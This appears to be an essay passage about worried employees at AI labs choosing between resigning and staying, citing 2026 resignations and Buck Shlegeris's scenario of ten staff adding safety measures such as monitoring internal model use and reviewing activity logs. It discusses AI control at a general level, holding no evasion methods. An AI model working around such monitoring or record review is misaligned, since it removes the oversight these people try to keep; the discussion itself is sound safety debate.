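Many concerned employees are deciding alone whether to leave, and those who have resigned publicly have varied widely in what they told outsiders. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes two resignations from the same week in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma warned in a letter to his colleagues at Anthropic that "the world is in peril", but did not say exactly why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and wrote an essay in The New York Times about the company's advertising strategy and the risk that ChatGPT would manipulate users, which gave journalists and regulators something specific to investigate.

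Some of the most senior people with similar fears have stayed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs" seems absurd to anyone who understands the stakes, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. While he works there, he can influence what OpenAI builds, but he also helps it build more powerful models. Someone in his position may find it hard to judge which effect is larger. High pay and admired colleagues make staying attractive either way.

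Most concerned employees have far less power than a chief scientist. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has described a scenario in which an AI company is in a great hurry and ten of its employees worry seriously about losing control of AI, but the company does not. He thinks the ten could still put some safety measures in place, as long as the company found it easier to let them do so than to fire them. They might, for example, monitor how colleagues use AI models inside the company or use the models for safety research.

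A critic with experience at Google replied that almost every useful safety measure disrupts other people's work. Even a simple monitoring system needs information from busy colleagues and might break software that barely works. The critic accepted that the ten could probably check records of the models' activity afterwards, since this would interrupt few people.

They also disagreed about computing power. Shlegeris assumed that ten people in a research staff of 1,000 might get 3 per cent of it, three times their share of the staff. The critic thought 0.3 per cent was more likely, because the company would value their work less than its other research. OpenAI's experience supports a low figure, since its whole team on controlling advanced AI reportedly got only 1 or 2 per cent.

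Ten people in that position could find evidence of danger and make some accidents less likely, but they probably could not delay a release unless one of them had to approve it or the company could not run its computing cluster without them. A researcher who is ready to leave can also tell management privately what would persuade her to stay. If the company badly needs her, it may agree to an outside evaluation or a delay. If it refuses, she can still resign publicly, although her managers will have had time to prepare for her departure.
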